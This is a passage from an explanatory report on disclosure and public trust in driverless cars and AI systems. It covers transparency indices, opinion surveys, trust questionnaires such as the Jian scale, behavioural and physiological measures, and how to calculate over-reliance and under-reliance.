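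The Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval laws, and the European Commission is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. So neither article applies directly to a driverless car. A cyclist injured by a robotaxi in Hamburg cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation of why the car failed to brake, and would have to rely on investigators, courts and the rules for vehicles.

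### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have no equivalent of a crash report for every serious failure, so researchers have tried to measure what developers disclose voluntarily. A team led from Stanford University compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100, with one point for each yes-or-no indicator they satisfy. The indicators cover how a company builds its models (including the data and computing power it uses), what the models can do, what risks they pose, and how people use them.

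The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The team had revised the indicators and the set of companies had changed, so the fall in the average is not an exact measure of changed behaviour. But the range from 14 to 95 shows that companies have a lot of choice in how much they publish.

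The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used agents and records 45 fields of information about each, taken mainly from public documents. It gave developers a chance to correct the entries. The index found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. The first edition covered 67 agents chosen by different criteria, so comparing the two editions does not reliably show a trend. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing, but a customer about to give the agent access to a live database cannot tell that developer from one that ran no tests.

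Like IEEE 7001, both indices measure how much companies disclose, not how safe their systems are. A developer could also gain points by publishing incomplete information if the scorer didn't notice what was missing, much as Cruise filled in the crash report form but left out information.

### Limits of disclosure

Disclosure is useful because it lets people outside a company check its safety claims, as journalists have done with Waymo's crash data.

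In their 2018 article *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold it accountable. They say that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, that it can expose people to harm, and that a company can hide what matters by releasing so much that no one can find it. They want people to examine the whole arrangement of software, staff and institutions, and to ask who can change it. The Cruise case supports their point about power, since the full video mattered because the DMV could take the cars off the road.

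Accurate crash counts can mislead. By late 2024, Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes to NHTSA and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noted that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road and collects more data from them. A manufacturer whose cars send back no data may never learn of a crash, so it can look safer than one that monitors its cars closely. Tesla reportedly disliked the reporting requirement partly because it thought the figures could mislead consumers, and Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing it.

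The complaint that the crash counts are confusing is fair, but repealing the reporting requirement is a poor remedy. NHTSA could reduce the confusion by publishing mileage beside the counts, which requires more disclosure. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reporting remains essential to the agency's work.

Trade secrets and privacy complicate disclosure. A full log of a robotaxi's journey could help a rival copy its design, and could reveal where a passenger lives or include footage of a bystander outside a clinic. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency conflicts with privacy and with security, since attackers can also use what a company publishes. These are good reasons to keep raw logs off the internet, but weaker reasons to withhold aggregate figures. The number of requests for remote help per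 thousand miles, for example, identifies no passenger and reveals little about how the software works.

People often reply that the public does not need to read any of this because experts can read it for them. Air passengers, for example, benefit from the work of investigators who study flight recorders. Experts can also see confidential material without publishing it, as NHTSA does with the written accounts of crashes that companies ask it to withhold.

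To assess an autonomous system's safety, experts need the company's records of its decisions as well as a description of the machine. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of a robotaxi fleet that repeatedly fails to yield in certain places. To find out whether biased data is responsible, auditors may need to know why developers added or changed particular training data. Those reasons are in the company's records, and auditors couldn't learn them by examining the finished network.

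Experts also need the power to demand what a company has not offered, and enough skill and time to notice that something is missing. The officials who met Cruise in October 2023 had the authority to ask for the video file, but at first they watched it over a video call that the company controlled. Certification schemes can have a similar weakness. When *AI Certification* (2021) reviewed IEEE's plan for an ethical AI quality mark, the organisers had not yet decided whether an auditor would verify companies' applications, without which the mark would rest only on the companies' own claims.

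The public also needs a way to judge the experts. O'Neill's test of competence, honesty and reliability applies to regulators and evaluators as much as to carmakers, and a regulator that depends on companies for its information may fail that test. Experts are easier to check when they publish their reasons, state what they were not allowed to see, and admit their mistakes. NHTSA's monthly crash file has gaps, but it lets a journalist in Austin find a crash that the agency has not investigated and ask why.

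## What surveys show about public trust

Pollsters have asked Americans about driverless cars for about a decade. In that time the cars have gone from experimental vehicles to a paid service with a long record of crash data, but public trust has not clearly risen.

### Fear since 2017

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who were afraid fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. In March 2018, Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe after its software repeatedly lost track of her movement. When AAA asked again that spring, 73% were afraid, as Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. A year after the crash, the figure was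 still 71%.

If AAA surveyed about 1,000 people each time, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than four points, so the ten-point rise was probably real. The timing makes the Tempe crash a plausible cause. But Hawkins mentions several high-profile crashes, two of them fatal, and the survey does not measure their effects separately. The other fatal crash involved a Tesla whose driver was using a Level 2 system, so some of the new fear of driverless cars may have come from a crash in a car that still needed a driver.

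Fear has also changed when no crash explains it. It fell by 15 points during 2017 without any event as obvious as Tempe, and CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) notes that fear jumped again in 2023. AAA usually publishes the survey in February or March, so the 2023 jump probably came before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October. In the first survey after that crash, fear was about as high as the year before. The survey also has no comparison group, since almost everyone AAA asks could have seen the same news.

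Drivers could also answer that they were unsure or would trust the car. The table also includes figures from Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) and from *AAA*, a 2025 summary by the radio station KQAK.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid of riding in a self-driving car was 17 points lower in 2025 than in early 2017, but the share who would trust the car was also lower. Only the "unsure" group had grown. Some drivers may have become less certain, or AAA may have changed how it offered that answer, since people choose "unsure" more readily when they see it on a list. AAA does not appear to have published a 2026 figure for the same question.

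AAA's research foundation runs a separate annual survey with a random sample. Its *Trends in U.S. drivers' perceptions and attitudes toward vehicle automation, 2019–2025* reports that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. The decline seems specific to road vehicles, since a general unease about automation would probably have affected trains as well.

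Gallup found a similar decline. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 13% of Americans in October 2025 thought roads would be safest if every car were driverless, down from 18% in 2018. The share who preferred all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, because trust did not rise as Waymo's evidence of low crash rates accumulated. But Gallup asked about driverless cars in general, and few respondents probably knew Waymo's figures.

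### Why surveys disagree

Some American surveys from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on public trust in driverless cars. In a Pew Research Center survey of a randomly recruited panel, 71% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports similar results from a larger university survey. But Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, found that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. For *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov surveyed volunteers from an online panel and weighted the sample to resemble the population.

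| Survey | Sample | Attitude | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 5,119 adults | 23% at least somewhat comfortable riding | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March | 8,567 adults | 25% comfortable riding alone | 7% |
| YouGov, May | 1,112 adult citizens | 32% would want to ride; 4% already had | 4% |
| Cox | Not given by Scripps News | 55% open to using robotaxis | 18% |

Question wording probably explains much of the difference in attitudes. Someone who is open to trying a robotaxi but expects to be nervous in it would count as a supporter in Cox's survey and as uncomfortable in Pew's.

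The finding that 18% of Americans, or nearly 50 million adults, have ridden in a self-driving car is harder to explain. Waymo's California fleet gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026. At that rate, it would need more than two and a half years to carry 50 million people, even if every ride carried someone new. Waymo also operates in other states, and some rides carry several people, but its ridership was much smaller until recently. Even Pew's 5%, about 13 million people, looks high. Some respondents may have counted rides in cars with driver assistance.

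A local survey also casts doubt on Cox's figure. Between February and May, the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. Only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the past year, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The national rate is unlikely to be more than three times as high, since most Americans live in places without such a service.

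Cox's sample may have contained too many of the people most likely to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3% of those with some college education or an associate degree. Careless answers can also inflate the figure for a rare experience. Suppose that 5% of people have really ridden and one respondent in 20 answers yes or no at random. The survey would then report 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 7%. This could explain the gap between Pew's figure and Batur and Pendyala's, but about 29% of respondents would have to answer at random to produce Cox's 18%. The use of a volunteer panel isn't enough to explain Cox's figure either, since YouGov used one and found 4%.

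YouGov also asked people in eight countries how comfortable they would feel riding in a self-driving car. The results below combine the "very" and "fairly" responses reported in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

| Country | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
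| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

Differences in experience cannot explain this ranking. Americans have had far more chances to ride than Poles, but 42% of Americans chose "very uncomfortable", compared with 20% of Poles.

People seem somewhat more willing to trust AI in general, although the questions are not directly comparable. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries, found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems and 66% used AI regularly. Many people therefore use AI without being willing to trust it, which is easier with a chatbot whose mistakes they can ignore than with a moving car.

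People's trust can also depend on conditions that a single question misses. In an August 2025 YouGov survey, 29% of Americans said they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, and 11% said they would be comfortable in any conditions. J.D. Power, a market research company, found that 54% of respondents would trust a driverless vehicle to pick up food but only 31% would trust it to carry their children, according to Auto Dealer Today. These answers are closer to what O'Neill wanted from polls because they specify what people would trust the car to do.

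Trust also depends on the kind of harm people are asked about. In Los Angeles County, only 9% of residents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A woman travelling alone at night might reasonably prefer a driverless car, even if she thinks it is more likely to crash, if she is more worried about a human driver.

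### People who have ridden

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone.

Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were very comfortable with them, compared with 5% of those who had not. People who are already comfortable are more likely to take a ride, which could produce this gap even if riding changed nobody's mind. For example, 67 of 1,000 adults might be very comfortable before anyone rides. If 20 of those 67 and 30 of the other 933 then take a ride, and nobody's mind changes, 20 of the 50 riders (40%) are very comfortable, compared with 47 of the 950 non-riders (5%).

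Riders also differ from non-riders in age and sex. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 13% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and income, but they cannot fully adjust for an interest in new technology that leads someone both to take a ride and to report feeling comfortable.

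Cox asked riders whether their opinion had changed, and 83% said that riding had improved it, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*. This is better evidence of an effect because it concerns change in the same people. But it relies on their memory of their earlier opinions, and it doesn't show how people who refuse to ride would react. Cox's count of riders is also doubtful, so it is unclear who these people were. A stronger test would offer free rides to a randomly chosen group and compare everyone in it, including those who declined, with people who received no offer.

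Similar problems affect comparisons between cities. InsideEVs reports that people in cities with Waymo service are more accepting of autonomous vehicles. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured them, but Waymo may also choose cities that already welcome it.

Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the same share wanted to be able to take over an autonomous vehicle if something went wrong. Riders and non-riders were about equally likely to hold these views.

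### Whether proof of safety would be enough

Few Americans believe driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In YouGov's May survey, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% chose a driverless car. About a third expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, while 21% expected a decrease. Publicising the crash records could help, but only if people who accepted the evidence then became willing to ride.

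Hawkins, in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*, reports on a March 2026 poll of 2,081 American consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group. When asked whether they would ride in a robotaxi, 53% refused and 26% were not currently considering it. When told to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never consider it and 22% were not currently considering it. Offered a choice between the perfectly safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, 12% chose the robotaxi and 56% chose the human driver. With a $5 discount on the robotaxi, 19% chose it and 48% chose the human driver.

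The poll suggests that many people have objections that a lower crash rate would not remove, but it does not prove that safety hardly matters. Respondents may not have believed the assumption of perfect safety, since no real car is perfectly safe. At least a third also said they did not use taxis or ride services and had no plans to, so some refusals had nothing to do with driverless cars.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged the risk from self-driving vehicles, and others judged the same risk from human drivers. By comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it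 would have to be about a hundred times lower than current traffic risk.

By Waymo's own figures, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury crashes (3.77 ÷ 0.67). That would meet the first standard if that standard applied to injuries, but would fall far short of the second. Waymo cannot yet show that it meets either standard for deaths.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reported three studies with 4,566 people in total. They found that people wanted self-driving cars to be extremely safe before they would switch to one, and attributed this to two biases. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs better than a person. The better-than-average effect is most people's tendency to think they drive better than most others, so they may believe they are safer than a car that is safer than the average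 driver.

The second bias, overrating one's own driving, could reasonably explain distrust among people who would be giving up driving themselves, but it explains less about taxi passengers. When YouGov asked people to compare a driverless car with their own driving, 72% thought their own was safer, only seven points more than the share who preferred an average driver to a driverless car. Most people's doubts therefore do not depend on an inflated opinion of their own skill.

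### Jobs and fairness

Some objections are about jobs rather than safety. In YouGov's American survey, 59% named job losses among drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. In Britain, more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs. Making the vehicles safer would not resolve this concern and could increase it, since a safer robotaxi can replace more drivers.

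KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles on safety and economics* describes a study by Behram Wali and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, based on 4,631 members of Pew's panel. About 85% expected driverless cars to cause job losses, and 46% expected them to widen the income gap, while 6% expected them to narrow it. The study came out in 2026 but uses data from 2021, when very few Americans could have used a robotaxi. It is therefore evidence that the economic worries predate today's services, but it doesn't measure current opinion.

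Wali argues that willingness to use driverless cars is closely related to these fears. But people with more education, higher incomes or greater awareness of the technology were both more willing to ride and more likely to expect job losses and inequality. Someone may enjoy the service and still object to how its benefits and harms are distributed. Wali recommends retraining and stronger support for displaced workers, which no explanation of the driving software could replace.

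### The British workshops

Most surveys record quick answers from people who may have thought little about the subject. The British government also wanted to know what people would think after learning more, because it was drafting the principles behind its "careful and competent" driver standard. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers.

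Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and discussed road casualty figures. They then considered how a vehicle should behave in particular situations and sorted cards describing different kinds of safety evidence. They completed surveys before and after the workshops.

Before the workshops, 38% of participants thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards 73% did, mainly because fewer were unsure. Many had found the phrase vague or thought it meant an average driver. Support grew once the researchers explained, with a graph, that it meant a standard well above average. The increase therefore depended on that explanation, and people who hear only the phrase may not be reassured.

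Participants described careful and competent driving mostly in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space for cyclists and adapting to the weather. They rarely mentioned crash rates unprompted, although they considered casualty figures important once they had seen them. When given a crash scenario, they assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash, and they seldom accepted the circumstances as an excuse. This fits Koopman's prediction that the public will judge robotaxis one incident at a time. One group of non-drivers instead argued that automated cars deserve some of the leniency people give human drivers.

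After the workshops, each participant chose the one kind of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle is safe:

| Evidence | People who chose it |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world safety outcomes, such as crash and injury data | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
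| Clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Personal or public experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Only 6 of the 84 respondents put explanations first, while nearly six times as many chose certification or audit by an independent body. Each person could choose only one answer, so the others may also have valued explanations. Non-drivers in the rural workshop said that clear, jargon-free accounts of how the vehicle would handle unusual situations were essential to building trust.

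Participants also firmly opposed letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles. They distrusted information coming directly from companies and looked to government bodies to set the standard and check compliance. Similarly, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents to an American poll said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. The group commissioned the poll while campaigning for such requirements.

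Several groups wanted videos of the vehicles in difficult situations, and some participants said that "seeing is believing". However, a company could show only its best drives, and even an honest video of one drive doesn't show how often the vehicles fail. The rural non-drivers partly anticipated these problems by asking for footage from sources other than the operator. Others wanted all the safety data to be public, even if they might never read it, because its availability alone would increase their trust.

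The 84 participants were not a representative sample, and they were saying what they thought would persuade them, not reacting to a real certificate. Independent approval can also be worth little, as with the Nimrod aircraft, whose adviser endorsed a safety case without checking it properly. Participants expected their demands to change, too. Some said they wanted so much evidence because the technology was new, and that they boarded planes without asking for any because flying was long established.

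## Measuring trust with questionnaires and behaviour

Opinion polls mostly ask about driverless cars in general. To measure how much someone trusts a particular system, researchers usually have the person use it or watch it working, then fill in a questionnaire. According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an estimated 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. Some researchers also record people's physical reactions or their behaviour, such as whether they accept the system's advice.

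### The Jian scale

The most widely used questionnaire comes from a 2000 paper by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is dependable".

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report on the same work for the US Air Force, describes how they built the scale. Previous questionnaires had followed their authors' theories of trust, but this team wanted to start from what people mean by the word. Seven graduate students of linguistics and English helped to choose 96 words that might relate to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust.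 Then 30 people judged how similar the 30 strongest words were to one another, which took 435 comparisons each. Only ten of them did this with machines in mind, and those ten people's judgments determined which words belonged together.

The researchers then wrote a statement for each group of words. For example, "cruel" and "harm" became a statement about harmful or injurious outcomes. The statement "The system is reliable" represents a group that included "reliability" and "honesty", but also "friendship" and "love".

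Nobody in these studies used an automated system. Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validation, for instance by checking that ratings and reliance both fall when a system gets worse. An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) found that the scale's development met 6 of 13 standards of good practice. The developers did not define trust, and they tested single words but may not have tested the final statements.

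They also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because words that people rated as close to trust were almost always rated as far from distrust (a correlation of −0.95 for machines). Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 ratings into one score. But the correlation only shows how people understand the words, and someone can feel both trust and distrust toward the same system. For example, a passenger may rely on a robotaxi's braking and be suspicious of what the company does with its camera footage.

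A single score can hide such mixed feelings. A rider who answers 6 to every statement scores (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12 ≈ 4.3, close to the 4 of a rider who answers 4 throughout. The first rider either has strong feelings in both directions or isn't reading the questions, while the second is neutral.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single score fitted the answers poorly, and only separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. This may be partly because people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones. But McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the scale valid and reliable for a range of AI applications. They also tested a shorter version, because the full scale is often too long for repeated use.

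The questionnaire may push scores upward. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version, which at least 100 reports had used unaltered, is skewed towards positive ratings. The order of the statements could contribute, because all five distrust statements come first. Someone who has just denied that a car is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may feel obliged to rate its integrity highly. A constant bias would do little harm when researchers compare two cars using the same form, but it would undermine a claim that an average score above the midpoint shows people trust a car.

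Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications, researchers alter the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few check whether the altered version still measures the same thing.

### Newer questionnaires

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a questionnaire with nine statements. Four concern understanding, such as whether the person knows the system's limitations, and five concern performance, such as whether the system performs consistently. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) lists the statements.

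A robotaxi passenger might rate the car's performance highly and their own understanding of it poorly, a difference that an overall average would hide. The understanding score is a self-assessment, so a passenger who feels sure of knowing the car's limits can still be wrong.

In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) base their 11-item Trust in AI Scale on ability, benevolence and integrity, the factors in Mayer and colleagues' model. The scale combines benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust" and treats ability separately as "functionality trust". *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* gives sample statements, such as that AI "cares about our well-being" (human-like) and that it is competent in its area of expertise (functionality).

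*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tried scoring benevolence and integrity separately but found a correlation of 0.97 between them, so people barely distinguished the two. The difference is familiar in people, since a kind friend may still break promises, but it may mean little for a machine. Moritz Körber's 19-item questionnaire, described in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, avoids some of this difficulty by asking about the intentions of the system's developers.

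Scharowski and colleagues point out that questions about capability and benevolence measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a questionnaire that instead measures willingness to follow a specific piece of advice.

### Behaviour and bodily signals

Watching what people do avoids the problems of questionnaires, but the same behaviour can have several causes.

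| What researchers record | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice | Trust | Boredom, a heavy workload, no alternative, or having reached the same answer already |
| Taking over the wheel | Distrust | Enjoyment of driving, or uncertainty about what the system can handle |
| Looking away from the road | Trust | Tiredness or distraction |
| A faster heartbeat, or sweat that makes the skin conduct electricity better | Distrust | Excitement, heat or stress about something else |

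Porter and Fealing note that people may rely on a system because they are bored or because a task is too demanding to do alone. People may also rely on a system because they have no alternative. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence but used it anyway, and one said it was the only option when stuck at 2 a.m.

Researchers can rule out one of these causes by asking for the person's own answer first. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. If someone changed their answer to match the aid's, they had not already agreed with it. But the method works only when people have time to answer twice, so it can't be used with a driver who is about to hit something.

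Behavioural measures suit driver assistance better than driverless cars. A driver using Level 2 assistance can watch the road or take the wheel at any moment, so a simulator records plenty of behaviour. A robotaxi passenger's main decision is whether to get in, which depends on the price, the weather and the alternatives as well as on trust.

Researchers could also estimate trust from bodily signals, which they can record throughout a ride. For *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025), 31 people took two simulated driverless rides of about 11 minutes each, while a wearable device measured their heart rate and a camera tracked their gaze and facial expressions. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after events such as a pedestrian crossing, up to 17 times in total. The best of several computer models identified the trust rating from these signals 94% of the time. Facial expressions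 contributed most and heart rate least.

The 94% figure is probably too high. The researchers filled in trust levels between the ratings by interpolation and cut the recordings into ten-second windows starting a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. If one was in the training data and the next in the test data, a model could succeed by recognising the person or the moment rather than detecting trust. The same signals accounted for at most 17% of the variation in comfort, even though people who reported more trust also reported much less discomfort. Facial expressions can also change for reasons unrelated to the car, such as the sad podcast played on the radio as one of the study's events.

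### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Even a perfect record of when people accept a system's outputs does not show whether they were right to. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that researchers must also know whether each output was correct. They can then calculate two error rates:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

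Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes/no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A person reviews each answer and accepts or rejects it. Because the questions are yes/no, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. The developer then gives the system a more confident tone without changing its answers, and the person reviews a similar set.

| | Original tone | Confident tone |
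|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 76% | 92% |
| Under-reliance | 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| Over-reliance | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 70 + 14 = 84% | 76 + 4 = 80% |

Trust, measured by how often the person accepted the system's outputs, rose when the system adopted a confident tone, but the person's decisions got worse. The person caught 14 of the system's mistakes before the change and only 4 afterwards. Accuracy after the change was 80%, the same as if the person had accepted every output, so the review added nothing.

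An acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone judges a system's outputs. If 80 of 100 outputs are right and 20 are wrong, a person who accepts 76 could have accepted only right ones, in which case 96% of their decisions were correct. They could also have accepted all 20 wrong ones and 56 right ones, in which case 56% were correct.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If accepting a wrong output did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the harm in the example would more than double, from 10 + 60 = 70 units to 4 + 160 = 164, while accuracy fell by only four points. This matters for AI agents because rejecting a sound action may waste a few minutes, while approving a bad one may delete a database.

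Over-reliance is hard to measure when a system is rarely wrong. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 actions, a researcher needs about 20,000 actions to observe 20 mistakes. Most experiments use a system that fails far more often, but people who see frequent mistakes may check more carefully than they would in ordinary use.

### Agreement between questionnaires and behaviour

Trust is only one influence on whether people rely on a system, so questionnaire measures of trust should match behaviour only partly. How closely they match varies a good deal between studies.

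*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between people's trust in an AI fact-checker and their tendency to follow its advice. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency (0.43 squared). People who trusted the system less used the underlying evidence more, and one said they had to check its claims because they did not trust it. Lower trust may therefore have made some people more careful.

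Porter and Fealing found no correlation (−0.03) between TOAST scores and reliance. They asked 294 people recruited online to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings with help from an automated sorter that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. In the last stage, people chose whether to hand over groups of four pictures to the sorter, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for mistakes. The researchers measured reliance by how sharply each person's choices changed as the penalty rose.

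This result is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it looks. Each person made at most 15 such choices, in random order, so the measure of reliance was noisy. The stakes were also low, because the points could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. Another 120 people quit before the end, most of them from the groups that had received an explanation of the sorter. Those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

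When questionnaires and behaviour disagree, the questionnaire is sometimes more sensitive to the system's quality. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's ratings mostly matched their reliance. But after feedback on an unhelpful assistant, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Measuring only ratings or only behaviour would have missed that people often followed bad advice from an assistant they considered unreliable.

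### Measuring calibration during use

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment can miss earlier changes in trust. *The more you know* (2019) describes two driving-simulator studies that measured trust repeatedly during automated drives. Trust generally rose, and malfunctions or requests for the driver to take over reduced it only temporarily. A single measurement after the drive might have missed these dips, when a driver is most likely to take the wheel.

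Some researchers want the system to measure users' trust and respond when that trust is too high or too low. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps two estimates between 0 and 1, one of the user's trust and one of its own trustworthiness. The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer, and partly on the user's ratings. If estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a small margin, the chatbot warns the user to check its output. If estimated trust is lower by more than that margin, the chatbot encourages the user to rely on it.

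Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, with 144 recorded steps in total. A hidden researcher added faults to some answers and judged how much each fault should lower the trustworthiness estimate. This estimate began at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. The users' trust, measured by a questionnaire, began between 0.54 and 0.75. The system therefore classed all 15 users as trusting the chatbot too little before it had answered any questions.

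A benchmark score and a questionnaire answer are not comparable just because both run from 0 to 1. The questionnaire was also scored incorrectly, counting greater concern about privacy as greater trust. During the tasks, estimated trust did not change after 16 of 25 drops in the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness. The gap between the two estimates was large enough to trigger a response at 103 of the 144 steps, but warnings alone had little effect. When estimated trust was too high, a warning alone left it unchanged 21 times out of 26.

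Ding and colleagues identify most of these weaknesses themselves and present the study as a test of their design, not as evidence about users. A commercial product with the same flaws would do more harm, because people would be encouraged to rely on it before they had any reason to trust it.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to find which questionnaire scores indicate too much or too little trust. They showed short videos of police facial recognition to 711 people and of payment by face to 227. Each person then completed the nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale and described their trust in words, from complete distrust to complete trust. The researchers used these descriptions to divide the scores into ranges. They treated moderate to high trust as desirable and complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust.

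Beltrão and colleagues chose the desirable range of trust scores on theoretical grounds and did not measure how well either technology works. If a facial recognition system often misidentified people, even moderate trust in it would be too high. They stress that scores must be interpreted in context.

### Why one score is not enough

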